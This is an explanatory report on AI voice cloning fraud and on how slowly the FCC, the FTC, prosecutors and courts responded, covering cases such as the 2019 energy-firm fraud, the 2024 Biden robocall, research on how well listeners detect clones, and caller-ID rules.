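# How Quickly Regulators and Institutions Responded to AI Voice Cloning Fraud

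## What is AI voice cloning fraud, and when did it begin?

AI voice cloning uses artificial intelligence to produce new speech that sounds like a particular real person, based on a recording of that person. It can let people who have lost the ability to speak talk in something close to their own voice. Voice cloning fraud is the use of a cloned voice to deceive a person or system and obtain money or access to an account. It works because people, and some banks' computers, treat a familiar voice as proof of who is calling. The first well-known case became public in 2019. Since then, telephone regulators, consumer protection agencies, prosecutors, banks, legislatures and the companies that sell cloning tools have each had to decide how to respond, and some took far longer than others.

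Cloned voices also cause harm other than fraud. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 569 incidents from an AI incident database and US complaint records, along with 1,067 first-hand reports. The risks it lists include lost privacy, damage to voice actors' livelihoods and psychological harm. One of its examples is a high school athletic director who cloned a principal's voice to fabricate racist statements, which falls outside the definition of fraud used here because it took nobody's money.

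### How a cloning system works

At Google, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, built a cloning system from three neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples). Newer systems differ in the details, but this design is probably the easiest to follow:

1. A "speaker encoder" takes a few seconds of someone talking and reduces them to a list of 256 numbers. The list describes the voice and largely ignores the words.
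2. A "synthesizer" takes that list, plus any typed text, and produces a spectrogram, which is a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment.
3. A "vocoder" turns the spectrogram into audible speech.

The speaker encoder makes cloning quick. The Google team trained it solely to give clips of the same person similar lists of numbers and clips of different people dissimilar ones, using 36 million utterances from 18,000 people. The trained encoder can describe voices outside that group, so copying a new person takes no retraining. The sample needs no transcript either. Banks that use voice authentication make much the same comparison between a caller's voice and a stored voiceprint to confirm the caller's identity, so a good clone is likely to be close to the customer's voiceprint.

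The audio needed to clone a voice fell from hours to seconds in the laboratory before any criminal case became public. *WaveGlow* (2018) describes a speech generator trained on about 24 hours of one person reading aloud. Jia and colleagues at Google wrote that systems with many speakers usually needed tens of minutes from each, while their own needed about five seconds. After that, poor quality held cloning back. Listeners rated the similarity between the Google clones and real recordings of the same people at 3.28 out of 5 for speakers new to the system, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of one person. The team also confirmed that its output was easy to tell from real speech.

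That gap closed over about the next five years. In January 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented Microsoft's VALL-E, which turns sound into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary and predicts the next code, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Given a three-second sample of a voice, it can speak a new sentence in that voice. It was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech by more than 7,000 people. It also preserved the emotion and background acoustics of the sample, which would help a scammer with a suitable clip imitate a frightened relative. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that the system's successor reached parity with human speech. By January 2026, cloning from a few seconds of audio was common in both open-source software and commercial services, according to *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026), which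 presents a system that clones a voice and holds a spoken conversation in real time.

### The forms the fraud takes

The oldest form is the distress scam, also called a grandparent or family emergency scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative who needs money in an emergency. For years callers did this without a computer, by sobbing into the phone, but a voice clone lets them sound like the actual relative. In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a man who said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Del Mastro followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico while her daughter was at work. The scam needed only a few seconds of cloned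 audio, because the man handled the rest of the call.

Voice cloning fraud first made the news as the impersonation of an executive. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reported that in March of that year criminals called the chief executive of a British energy firm, posing as his boss, the head of the German parent company. They told him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. He recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and sent the money. The criminals called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. He refused because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. The first payment had already moved from Hungary to Mexico.

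This is the first reported voice cloning fraud. People often call it the first, but an official at Europol, the European police agency, said it was unclear whether earlier cases had gone unreported or undetected. Even the use of AI is an inference by the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, whose fraud expert Rüdiger Kirsch believed that the callers had used commercial voice software. Kirsch had tried one such product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. Investigators identified no suspects who might have confirmed the use of AI. It is also uncertain in the Martinez call, where the main evidence of a clone is a mother's certainty that she heard her daughter. Some victims never realise that a voice was artificial, and others may mistake an ordinary actor on a bad line for AI.

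In 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a multinational British engineering company, paid out HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The worker had at first suspected phishing but dropped the suspicion because the people on the call looked and sounded right. This is the largest and most famous of the executive impersonation cases, but it is hard to use for measuring responses to voice cloning because the fake faces also helped persuade the worker.

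Criminals can also clone an official's voice. The best-known example is the January 2024 robocall (an automatically placed call that plays an artificial or recorded voice) in which a clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call was meant to suppress votes, so it was not fraud in the sense used here, but it greatly influenced what regulators did next.

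In the remaining form of the fraud, a criminal calls a bank using a clone of a customer's voice. Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, describes a 2020 case in the United Arab Emirates in which criminals cloned a company director's voice, called the company's bank manager with an urgent request, and got approval for a $35 million transfer. Xavier's account is second-hand, and the paper makes mistakes about other cases, moving the British energy firm to the Emirates in one passage and turning the Arup employee into a bank manager in another. But Sharma and colleagues also mention fraudulent transfers of more than $35 million that criminals authorised with synthetic executive voices, which looks like the same case. The clone in the Emirates deceived a person, but where a bank relies on voice authentication it has to deceive software, and *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice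 Detection* (2023) noted reports that clones could already do so.

### Whether people can hear the difference

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports an experiment that later papers often cite. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 US residents with ElevenLabs, the commercial service behind the Biden robocall, using two short clips per person. They then played 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, and 83% of the time when one was a clone. The median was 11% for pairs of different people whom the researchers had matched for similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to every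 pair.

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose with the length of the clip, and Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

These listeners could concentrate on the voices, which is much harder for a parent who has just heard the word "kidnapped". But they did not know any of the speakers. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes a study in which researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the real recordings, while friends rated them lower or about the same. A mother may well notice something that a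 stranger would miss, although a burst of sobbing over the phone gives her little to go on.

Follow-up studies have mostly been more worrying. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 40 real voices and 40 clones of them to 50 listeners, who labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. A separate group heard the same 40 real recordings mixed with generic AI voices that copied nobody, and labelled 41% of the AI voices and 81% of the real ones as human. Listeners were therefore less likely to judge the same real recordings as human when they heard them alongside clones.

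*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online listening game with 1,768 players and fakes from 138 systems, and compares the results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, which Müller and Choong interpret as growing distrust of genuine recordings. Some of that fall may have come from the better fakes in the game, with no change in how people hear voices day to day. For fakes from commercial services, which criminals can easily use, players were right 61.3% of the time, almost exactly the figure that Barrington and colleagues found.

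The newest study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners took a clone and a real recording for the same person in 59% of responses, well below the earlier figure of 83%. But they matched two real recordings of one person, taken from different interviews or podcasts, only 69% of the time, so clones scored about ten points lower than real recordings. People sound different from one day to the next, and listeners who don't know them well make mistakes even without AI. The main set of clones came from a single commercial system, so other systems could do better or worse.

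Most of these experiments used neutral sentences. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scam scripts about bank and tax fraud, lotteries and prizes, and listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is weak evidence because the study had only 22 participants and 16 clips, and it used stock AI voices instead of clones. But the larger studies are enough to show that advice to listen for a robotic tone will protect few people.

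### Three dates to measure from

Governance lag is the time between a harm becoming possible or visible and an institution's response to it. The measured lag depends heavily on the starting point, and there are three reasonable choices.

The earliest starting point for measuring the response is March 2019, when the criminals rang the British energy firm. Anyone watching for new kinds of fraud could have begun work once the Wall Street Journal published the story later that year. In 2018, Jia and colleagues had already named impersonation without consent as a possible misuse of their research. Still, this is a harsh standard, because it expects institutions to have acted on one case in which an insurer had only inferred that AI was used.

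Around early 2023, members of the public became able to clone a voice convincingly and cheaply from seconds of audio. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*, from July 2023, described dramatic breakthroughs that year and easy access through low-cost commercial services. By March 2023, Fortune was reporting on scammers who imitated relatives, and a subscription to ElevenLabs with instant cloning later cost as little as $5 a month. The change has no exact date, since a security researcher told the Journal in 2019 that a few companies already sold quick voice impersonation and that using it didn't require a PhD in mathematics.

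The last option is to measure from the event that prompted a particular response, such as the New Hampshire robocall. If an agency had issued a rule in March 2024 because of that call, its lag would be five years from the first reported crime, a little over one year from the arrival of cheap tools, or two months from the robocall, depending on the start date chosen. The trigger date is the right one for judging how fast an agency can move once it has decided to. But it makes slow institutions look faster than they were, because it counts only from when they began to pay attention, and it gives no figure for those that never responded. For comparing institutions, early 2023 is probably the fairest date, since from then on any of them could have seen both the tools and the victims.

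## What did US telephone regulators do about AI voices?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone companies and robocalls in the United States. In February 2024, about a year after cheap voice-cloning tools appeared, it declared that a 1991 law on artificial and recorded voices already applied to cloned voices. Stopping the calls has been much harder because it depends on thousands of telephone companies checking who their customers are. In 2026 the FCC was still proposing detailed rules to require these checks.

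### The law and the first inquiry

The 1991 law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), forbids anyone to call a home line "using an artificial or prerecorded voice" to deliver a message unless the person called has agreed beforehand. It has a similar ban for mobile phones. Emergency calls are exempt, and the FCC can exempt other kinds. Congress had found that people considered automated calls a nuisance regardless of what the calls said or who sent them. The legal test is therefore whether the recipient consented, whether or not the message is true. Recipients can sue for $500 per violation, which a court can triple if the caller broke the law knowingly.

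On November 16, 2023, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023) opened a formal inquiry into AI and robocalls. The commissioners asked how to define AI for this purpose, how it might harm call recipients, and whether it could help block unwanted calls. They had largely settled the main legal question, writing that the ban on artificial voices already covered AI that generates human speech.

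The FCC relied partly on its 2020 decision about soundboards, which are programs that let a live operator hold a conversation by clicking on recorded phrases. Companies using soundboards had argued that these calls were equivalent to talking with a person. The FCC rejected this argument because the TCPA has no exception for technologies that claim to be equivalent to a live person.

On January 16, 2024, the day the comment period ended, 26 state attorneys general filed a letter, which JD Supra summarised, proposing restrictions on AI in telemarketing calls. They wanted the FCC to treat any AI-generated human voice as an artificial voice under the TCPA. USTelecom, a trade association of telephone companies, also asked the FCC to confirm that the law applied, and no commenter opposed that reading.

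### The Biden robocall

Five days later, on Sunday, January 21, thousands of New Hampshire voters received the call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. The state's presidential primary was two days away. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the call. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools, and who made two versions of the recording with ElevenLabs and sent them back that morning. Kramer's father paid $150 for them. Kramer had included the word "malarkey" in the script because he considered it Biden's catchphrase.

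Kramer also chose a false number to appear on voters' phones, a practice called caller ID spoofing. He searched campaign finance records for someone connected with the effort to write in Biden's name on the ballot, and picked the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls in about an hour, the last at 7:12 p.m. The former chair, who knew nothing about the plan, had to leave dinner that evening to deal with confused voters who were calling back.

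The event that pushed cloned voices up the FCC's agenda was therefore political, and nobody lost money. But the commissioners also knew about voice cloning fraud. In a statement published with the ruling that followed, Commissioner Geoffrey Starks cited press reports from March and April 2023, almost a year earlier, about families who had heard what seemed to be a relative in danger.

The commissioners adopted a declaratory ruling on February 2 and released it on February 8, 18 days after the robocall. A declaratory ruling formally states how an existing law applies, so the FCC didn't need to write a new rule, and this one took effect the day it was released. Kramer later exaggerated when he claimed that the regulations would never have changed without his stunt. The FCC had published the same conclusion two months before he acted and already had the comments it had asked for. The FCC probably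 ruled sooner because of the robocall, but the ruling's content would have been much the same without it.

### How the FCC read "artificial or prerecorded voice"

Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded" in the TCPA, so the question was whether the ordinary meanings of those words cover AI voices. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) argues that they do. A cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, and it is also prerecorded when AI plays recorded speech to the person who answers. Either way, the caller needs consent before making the call.

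The commissioners then rejected the objection that a sufficiently good AI voice amounts to a live human. They again applied the soundboard decision, which held that a live operator who chooses which recordings to play is still using recordings. They concluded that the law does not exempt technology that merely resembles a live conversation.

The FCC's reading of the TCPA, that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices, is fairly natural and had support outside the agency. In 2023 a federal appeals court, in *Trim v. Reward Zone USA*, described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound that originates with artificial intelligence. One of the senators behind the 1991 law had also said the FCC would have the flexibility to deal with future technologies. Because the FCC's conclusion rests mainly on the wording of the TCPA, a court could reach it without giving the agency's opinion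 any special weight.

Under the FCC's ruling, AI voices remain legal in robocalls if the recipient has consented. JD Supra criticised the title of the FCC's news release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", for going further than the ruling. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, makes the same correction. Callers who use AI voices must also identify themselves at the start of the message. Telemarketers need the consent in writing and must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

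### What the ruling covers, and what it misses

The Biden robocall is the simplest case because the FCC did not need a ruling on AI to apply the TCPA to it. The company that placed the call sent the same recording to thousands of people who had not asked for it. It would have counted as a prerecorded call even if a human impressionist had done the voice.

A criminal who automatically calls hundreds of grandparents with a cloned voice begging for bail money is also clearly covered. The kind of call that Deborah Del Mastro received in Martinez, in which a man spoke live and then played what sounded like her daughter crying, is probably covered too. If the crying was a clone, the man was doing what a soundboard operator does, and speaking live on the same call would not exempt him.

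It is harder to say whether the restrictions cover a criminal who speaks into software that changes his voice into someone else's as he talks. The FCC called cloned voices artificial mainly because no person is speaking, but here a person is speaking and the software only alters the sound. However, the ruling also includes technology that copies a real person's voice from an audio clip to make it appear that this person is on the call, which closely describes what the criminal is doing. The legal commentary *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (Inside Global Tech, 2024) interprets the restrictions as applying even when a live agent controls the artificial voice, which is probably right. Still, the soundboard decision was about an operator choosing recordings, and a defendant could argue that speaking through a filter is different.

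Some important frauds seem to fall outside the TCPA, whose limits on artificial voices protect home lines, mobile phones and a few special categories such as emergency lines. The ban on calls to home lines would not apply if a criminal used an executive's cloned voice to call an ordinary office landline, as may have happened at the British energy firm, or a customer's cloned voice to call a bank's customer service number. A fake video meeting like the one that deceived the Arup employee may not count as a telephone call.

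The TCPA requires consent from the person who answers the call, not from the person whose voice the caller has copied. Even if Biden had approved a cloned message, sending it to people who had not agreed to receive it could still have been unlawful. A company whose customers have agreed to automated calls could meet the TCPA's consent requirement while using an actor's voice without the actor's permission, though other laws might prohibit this.

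The FCC argued that requiring consent gives people the right to avoid AI-voice calls, or at least a reason to be cautious when they get one. This helps with telemarketing but does very little for a mother who believes she is hearing her daughter, because she does not know the voice is artificial. A consent rule also will not deter a thief who is already committing a serious crime.

The ruling did add certainty for people who sue. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, stressed that state attorneys general could now pursue those behind the calls and claim damages. This helps when investigators can identify a caller who lives in the United States and has money. But many voice cloning criminals are anonymous, and Del Mastro's money went to Mexico.

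### Tracing the call and punishing those behind it

Investigators took about two weeks to find the source of the Biden robocall. Calls often pass through several companies, and the Industry Traceback Group, an industry body, asks each one in turn where it got the call. This process led to Lingo Telecom, which had put a number of the calls onto the network. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer, and Life named a related business, Voice Broadcasting, which had been working for Kramer.

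On February 6 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told other telephone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo had not dealt with the problem within 48 hours. This was a serious threat because a telephone company cannot stay in business if it cannot pass on calls. The acquaintance who had made the clone made Kramer's part public by speaking to NBC News on February 23, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

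The FCC proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo in May 2024 and settled for $1 million in August. Lingo also agreed to check its customers more thoroughly. The commissioners finalized Kramer's proposed $6 million fine on September 26, eight months after the calls. They started from $1,000 per call, the figure they had used in earlier spoofing cases, and doubled it because Kramer had acted deliberately and caused serious harm. They then multiplied it by the 3,000 calls that staff had checked individually. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call, or about $135 million for all 9,581 calls.

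Neither penalty relied on the TCPA. According to Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024), both proposed fines concerned the false caller ID, and neither was based on the AI voice. Covington's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) also notes that the FCC had not accused Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA's robocall limits. Kramer had violated the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Lingo's offence was vouching for a number its customer had no right to use.

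The FCC did not explain why it used the caller ID law, but that law probably made the case easier to prove. Under it, the content of a call doesn't matter, and the agency doesn't have to prove that a violation was wilful or repeated. Kramer had told investigators that he picked the number on purpose, so the central facts were beyond dispute. A TCPA case would have raised questions about consent and exemptions for different kinds of line, and probably an argument about applying a February ruling to calls from January. A TCPA case was still possible, since the FCC had used that law in 2023 to fine two men $5,134,000 for robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020.

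The ruling on AI voices therefore played almost no part in the case that made it famous. Kramer would have broken the same caller ID law if he had used a human impressionist or his own voice. AI affected the punishment slightly, because the commissioners cited his misuse of it as one reason for a heavier fine. But they could punish him because the caller ID law is technology-neutral, meaning that it forbids a kind of conduct whatever tool the offender uses.

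### An acquittal, a default judgment and an unpaid fine

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The acquittal did not cancel the FCC's fine, which was based on a different law and did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Kramer also lost a separate civil suit. The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that promotes voting, and three voters who had received the call sued him and the three companies in March 2024. The companies settled in 2025, with Life and Voice Broadcasting agreeing in May to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025). Kramer never responded, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as true.

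The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), written by a magistrate judge in October, found Kramer liable under the federal Voting Rights Act, New Hampshire election law and the TCPA. All three voters had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway, but the attempt was enough for liability. Each was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under state law, and the magistrate recommended tripling the total to $7,500 per voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. District Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendation, The Center Square reported. The court also permanently banned Kramer from running similar schemes, according to *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Free Speech For People.

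The TCPA eventually accounted for $4,500 of the $22,500 judgment against Kramer. The magistrate held him liable for what the calling companies did on his behalf, even though he had not dialled any numbers himself. The same reasoning could apply in fraud cases, so that people couldn't escape the law by hiring someone else to send cloned voices. The judgment is a weak test of the FCC's view of AI, however, because Kramer, who commissioned the clone, was not there to argue against that view.

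Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer would not pay the three voters, called their suit a publicity stunt, and had not paid the FCC's $6 million fine. The FCC cannot seize the money itself and has to refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which can sue for it. When Rosenworcel announced the fine, she promised that people who flood phones with such calls would pay. Lingo did agree to pay, presumably because it needed the FCC's permission to stay in business.

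### Why a verified number can still mislead

Lingo's violation involved STIR/SHAKEN, the system by which US telephone companies vouch for the number a call displays. Congress ordered it in a 2019 law, and the FCC's main deadline for companies to adopt it was June 30, 2021. It works like a signed label:

1. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature and a grade. An A means that the company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the number, and a C means that it can vouch for neither.
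2. The signature and grade travel with the call through any other companies along the way.
3. The recipient's telephone company checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

The weak point is the first step, when a phone company grades the call. The signature can prove which company awarded the grade and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that the company had good grounds for it. Lingo gave the spoofed Biden calls an A, relying on a general assurance from its customer that the customer would use only numbers it had a right to use.

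Lingo was not unusual. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites an industry analysis that found 89.4% of calls from the ten telephone companies generating the most robocalls carried an A. Another company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. These figures come from firms that sell services in this market and don't measure exactly the same thing, but both suggest that the problem is concentrated in a small number of identifiable companies. Companies that originate calls earn more when they carry more calls, so some have little reason to turn away bad customers. The technical standard also lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number.

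STIR/SHAKEN has two other limits. It works only on internet-based telephone networks, and parts of the US system still use older equipment. It also checks the caller's number but not the voice, so a criminal who calls from a number he has properly rented can correctly receive an A rating while impersonating somebody's grandson. Accurate numbers would still help some victims. The head of the British energy firm refused a further payment partly because the call came from an Austrian number.

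### Proposals since the ruling

In August 2024 the FCC proposed new rules specifically for AI-generated calls, published in the Federal Register that September as *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Callers would have had to mention AI when asking people for consent and disclose at the start of a call that the voice was artificial. Final comments were due October 25, according to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024). The proposal does not appear to have become a rule. It would have done little against fraud, since only honest callers would make the announcement, and people used to hearing it might trust a call without it.

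Under Brendan Carr, who succeeded Rosenworcel as chair in 2025, the FCC has concentrated on the identity of callers and on the companies that carry their calls. In October 2025 it proposed that phones should show a verified caller name along with an A-graded number. The proposal particularly targeted illegal calls from abroad (Covington, *FCC Seeking Comment on Issues Related to Caller ID and TCPA Compliance*, 2025), and it would also loosen some TCPA rules. Hutnik and Wainwright report in *Look Who's Calling* (2025) that the FCC was considering changes to the telephone number that callers must give in prerecorded messages, so it was seeking more information about callers on phone displays and perhaps less in prerecorded messages.

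Three proposals followed in 2026. The first, on April 30, would give the companies that originate calls more specific duties to check new and renewing customers. The FCC voted 3–0 to seek comment on it (*FCC Proposes Stronger "Know Your Customer" Rules*, 2026). Chairman Carr said that some of these companies were not doing enough to vet their customers (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026).

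The May 20 proposal covers companies that accept calls from other telephone companies. They must already take reasonable steps to know who is sending them traffic, but the FCC has let them choose the steps. The proposal would require them to collect a real business address, the names and identity documents of owners, and details of any criminal or regulatory investigations in the past five years. The FCC thinks this is practical because only about 10,900 voice providers are registered in its database, compared with hundreds of millions of telephone lines.

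The May proposal would also tighten the A grade. A company could award one if it had assigned the number to the customer itself, or if the customer presented a digital certificate from the company that had. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would no longer be enough, and the FCC cites Lingo as its example of what it wants to rule out. The FCC made the proposal 28 months after the Biden robocall. If the commissioners adopt it, companies would have at least 12 months before the new duties to check other providers took effect, and another six months to review the providers they already deal with.

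On July 22 the FCC proposed stricter entry conditions for its Robocall Mitigation Database, the register in which telephone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. A company that is not in the register cannot pass its calls to others, so removal is much like the action threatened against Lingo. Carr linked the proposal to a new federal working group on payment fraud that includes the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

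Banks want the FCC to act much faster during an attack. In *Testimony of Paul Benda*, Benda (2026) told a Senate committee on July 29 that the American Bankers Association had drafted legislation for a rapid-response process. The FCC would aim to act within 24 hours, where practicable, against large spoofing campaigns still under way. It could warn telephone companies about the traffic, issue temporary orders to stop, or direct companies to block particular calls. Companies that complied in good faith would have legal protection, and those the FCC acted against could contest the decision.

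The draft would also let the FCC demand a bond of up to $100,000 from telephone companies that register with it. Benda supports this because, he says, fraudulent companies can open, carry huge numbers of calls and disappear before anyone collects a fine. He described one that carried more than 136 million calls in a month, most of them apparently illegal, within two months of opening. Banks have an interest in this argument because they may bear less responsibility for scams if telephone companies bear more. Even so, his example and Kramer's unpaid $6 million fine are good reasons to doubt that fines alone will work.

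A 24-hour process would be much faster than the 16 days that passed between the Biden robocall and the order to Lingo. It would still have been too late to stop that robocall, which was over in about an hour. It would also do little for someone like Del Mastro, because the process is for large campaigns and a distress scam can be a single call to one family.

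## What did consumer protection agencies and prosecutors do?

The FCC's powers cover telephone calls, so fraud is mainly a matter for other agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can sue those who deceive consumers, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges against them. An FTC rule against impersonating governments and businesses took effect in April 2024, but the agency has not extended it to criminals who pose as a victim's relative. Federal prosecutors did not need a new rule, because fraud was already a crime with or without a cloned voice. Even so, what is probably their largest AI impersonation case became public only in November 2026, when they charged three men over a scheme that allegedly took $129 million from companies.

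### Why the FTC wrote a rule against impersonation

The FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, already made it illegal to impersonate someone to deceive consumers. But the FTC lacked a quick way to get victims' money back. It had long asked federal courts to order repayment directly, but the Supreme Court sharply limited this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in April 2021. The agency can still go straight to court for the money when a company or person breaks a specific FTC rule, so a rule against impersonation would give it a faster way to recover victims' losses.

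The FTC took the first formal step toward the rule in December 2021, eight months after the court's decision. Cheap voice cloning arrived more than a year later, so it cannot have been the reason the FTC started. The agency proposed the rule's text in the autumn of 2022, held a hearing in May 2023 and approved the final rule 3–0 in February 2024. The rule took effect about 27 months after the first step. Much of that time went to two rounds of public comment and the hearing, which the law requires the FTC to offer for this kind of rule. The FCC's ruling on AI voices avoided most of these steps because it created no new rule.

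The rule makes it illegal to "materially and falsely pose as" a government body, a business or an officer of either. It applies regardless of the technology used, and none of the FTC's examples, such as fake government seals, lookalike email addresses and a caller who claims to be from the clerk's office, needs AI. A criminal who uses a chief executive's cloned voice is posing as an officer of a business, so the rule covers the fraud against the British energy firm, at least in principle. It also covers a caller who pretends to be from the victim's bank. The FTC can now seek civil penalties as well as recover money, according to a law firm's note, *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*.

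The rule does not cover the distress scam, because a caller who imitates somebody's daughter is not posing as a government or a business. The call is still illegal, but the FTC cannot use this rule to recover the money.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a cloned voice under the rule. It would have trouble doing so because it needs a defendant it can identify who still has the money. The same obstacles limit the FCC, and the FTC cannot imprison anyone.

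### The proposal on relatives and toolmakers

On the day it approved the rule, the FTC proposed two additions. The first would ban the impersonation of individuals, including by scammers posing as relatives. The second would make it illegal to supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that they would be used for impersonation.

AI was much more prominent here than in the original rule. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said fraudsters were using AI "to impersonate individuals with eerie precision" and mentioned voice cloning by name. Her written statement cited a September 2023 news report on the rise of voice cloning scams. The FTC's example of a supplier was an AI platform that makes images, video or text. The example left out audio, although a company that sells cloned voices would be an obvious target.

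The second addition mattered more for voice cloning because it targeted companies that the FTC could find. A scam caller may be anonymous and abroad, but the cloning service may well have an American address, a bank account and customer records. The FCC had applied the same kind of pressure to Lingo, the telephone company that put the Biden robocall on the network.

In 2022, the FTC proposed making it unlawful to provide the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonation, a legal phrase for the things someone needs to carry out a deception. After objections, it left that clause out of the final rule for further study. It tried again in 2024 but dropped that version too, "at this time", in *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), a Federal Register notice published that December. The FTC gave no reason beyond further consideration, but the notice describes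 the opponents' arguments.

Six organisations had asked for a hearing. They were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, three technology industry groups, and two policy organisations called the Abundance Institute and TechFreedom. All six disputed the clause on suppliers:

- The Abundance Institute argued that liability of this kind requires a company to pass on a false or misleading statement itself, and that the FTC had not identified a single incident of this.
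- The industry groups asked whether companies would have to police the misuse of their products, what that would cost, and whether it would discourage useful tools.
- Andreessen Horowitz objected to the words "reason to know", which could make a company liable for something it did not actually know. It also disputed the FTC's statement that the change would impose no compliance costs.
- TechFreedom asked whether the clause would apply to AI tools covered by Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post.

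The strongest of these objections is the one to "reason to know." Any company that sells voice cloning has reason to know that some of its customers will commit fraud. If this general knowledge were enough, the company could be liable for every crime committed with its product, and only the largest firms could take that risk. But the FTC could have limited the clause to companies that ignored warning signs about a particular customer, such as a user who uploads a stranger's voice and types a plea for bail money. That would have been a much lighter burden, close to what the FCC expects of telephone companies. The claim that compliance would cost nothing was weak, because a company that can be sued over what its customers do will spend money checking them.

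The ban on impersonating individuals had far less opposition. Andreessen Horowitz and one of the industry groups, the Software & Information Industry Association, explicitly supported it, and none of the six raised a factual dispute about it. The FTC held a hearing on this ban alone on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of president. It allowed nine organisations to speak for 15 minutes each, including a coalition of privacy and consumer groups and the watchdog Truth in Advertising.

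The ban, an easy and popular change that would have covered the call to Deborah Del Mastro, does not appear to have become law. Truth in Advertising's timeline of the rulemaking, *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, ends with the hearing. In September 2026, 20 months after that hearing, the FTC (2026) still described its rule as one about governments and businesses.

In its September announcement, the FTC returned to the idea of holding intermediaries responsible, this time online platforms. It asked the public whether it should update the rule to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams, and it is considering requirements for platforms whose advertising systems help these scams reach consumers (McDermott, 2026, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation*). This could reduce fake advertisements in which a celebrity's cloned voice recommends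 an investment, but it would not affect telephone calls or the companies that make the clones. The proposal is at an early stage, and if it takes as long as the original rule did, it will not be in force until about the end of 2028.

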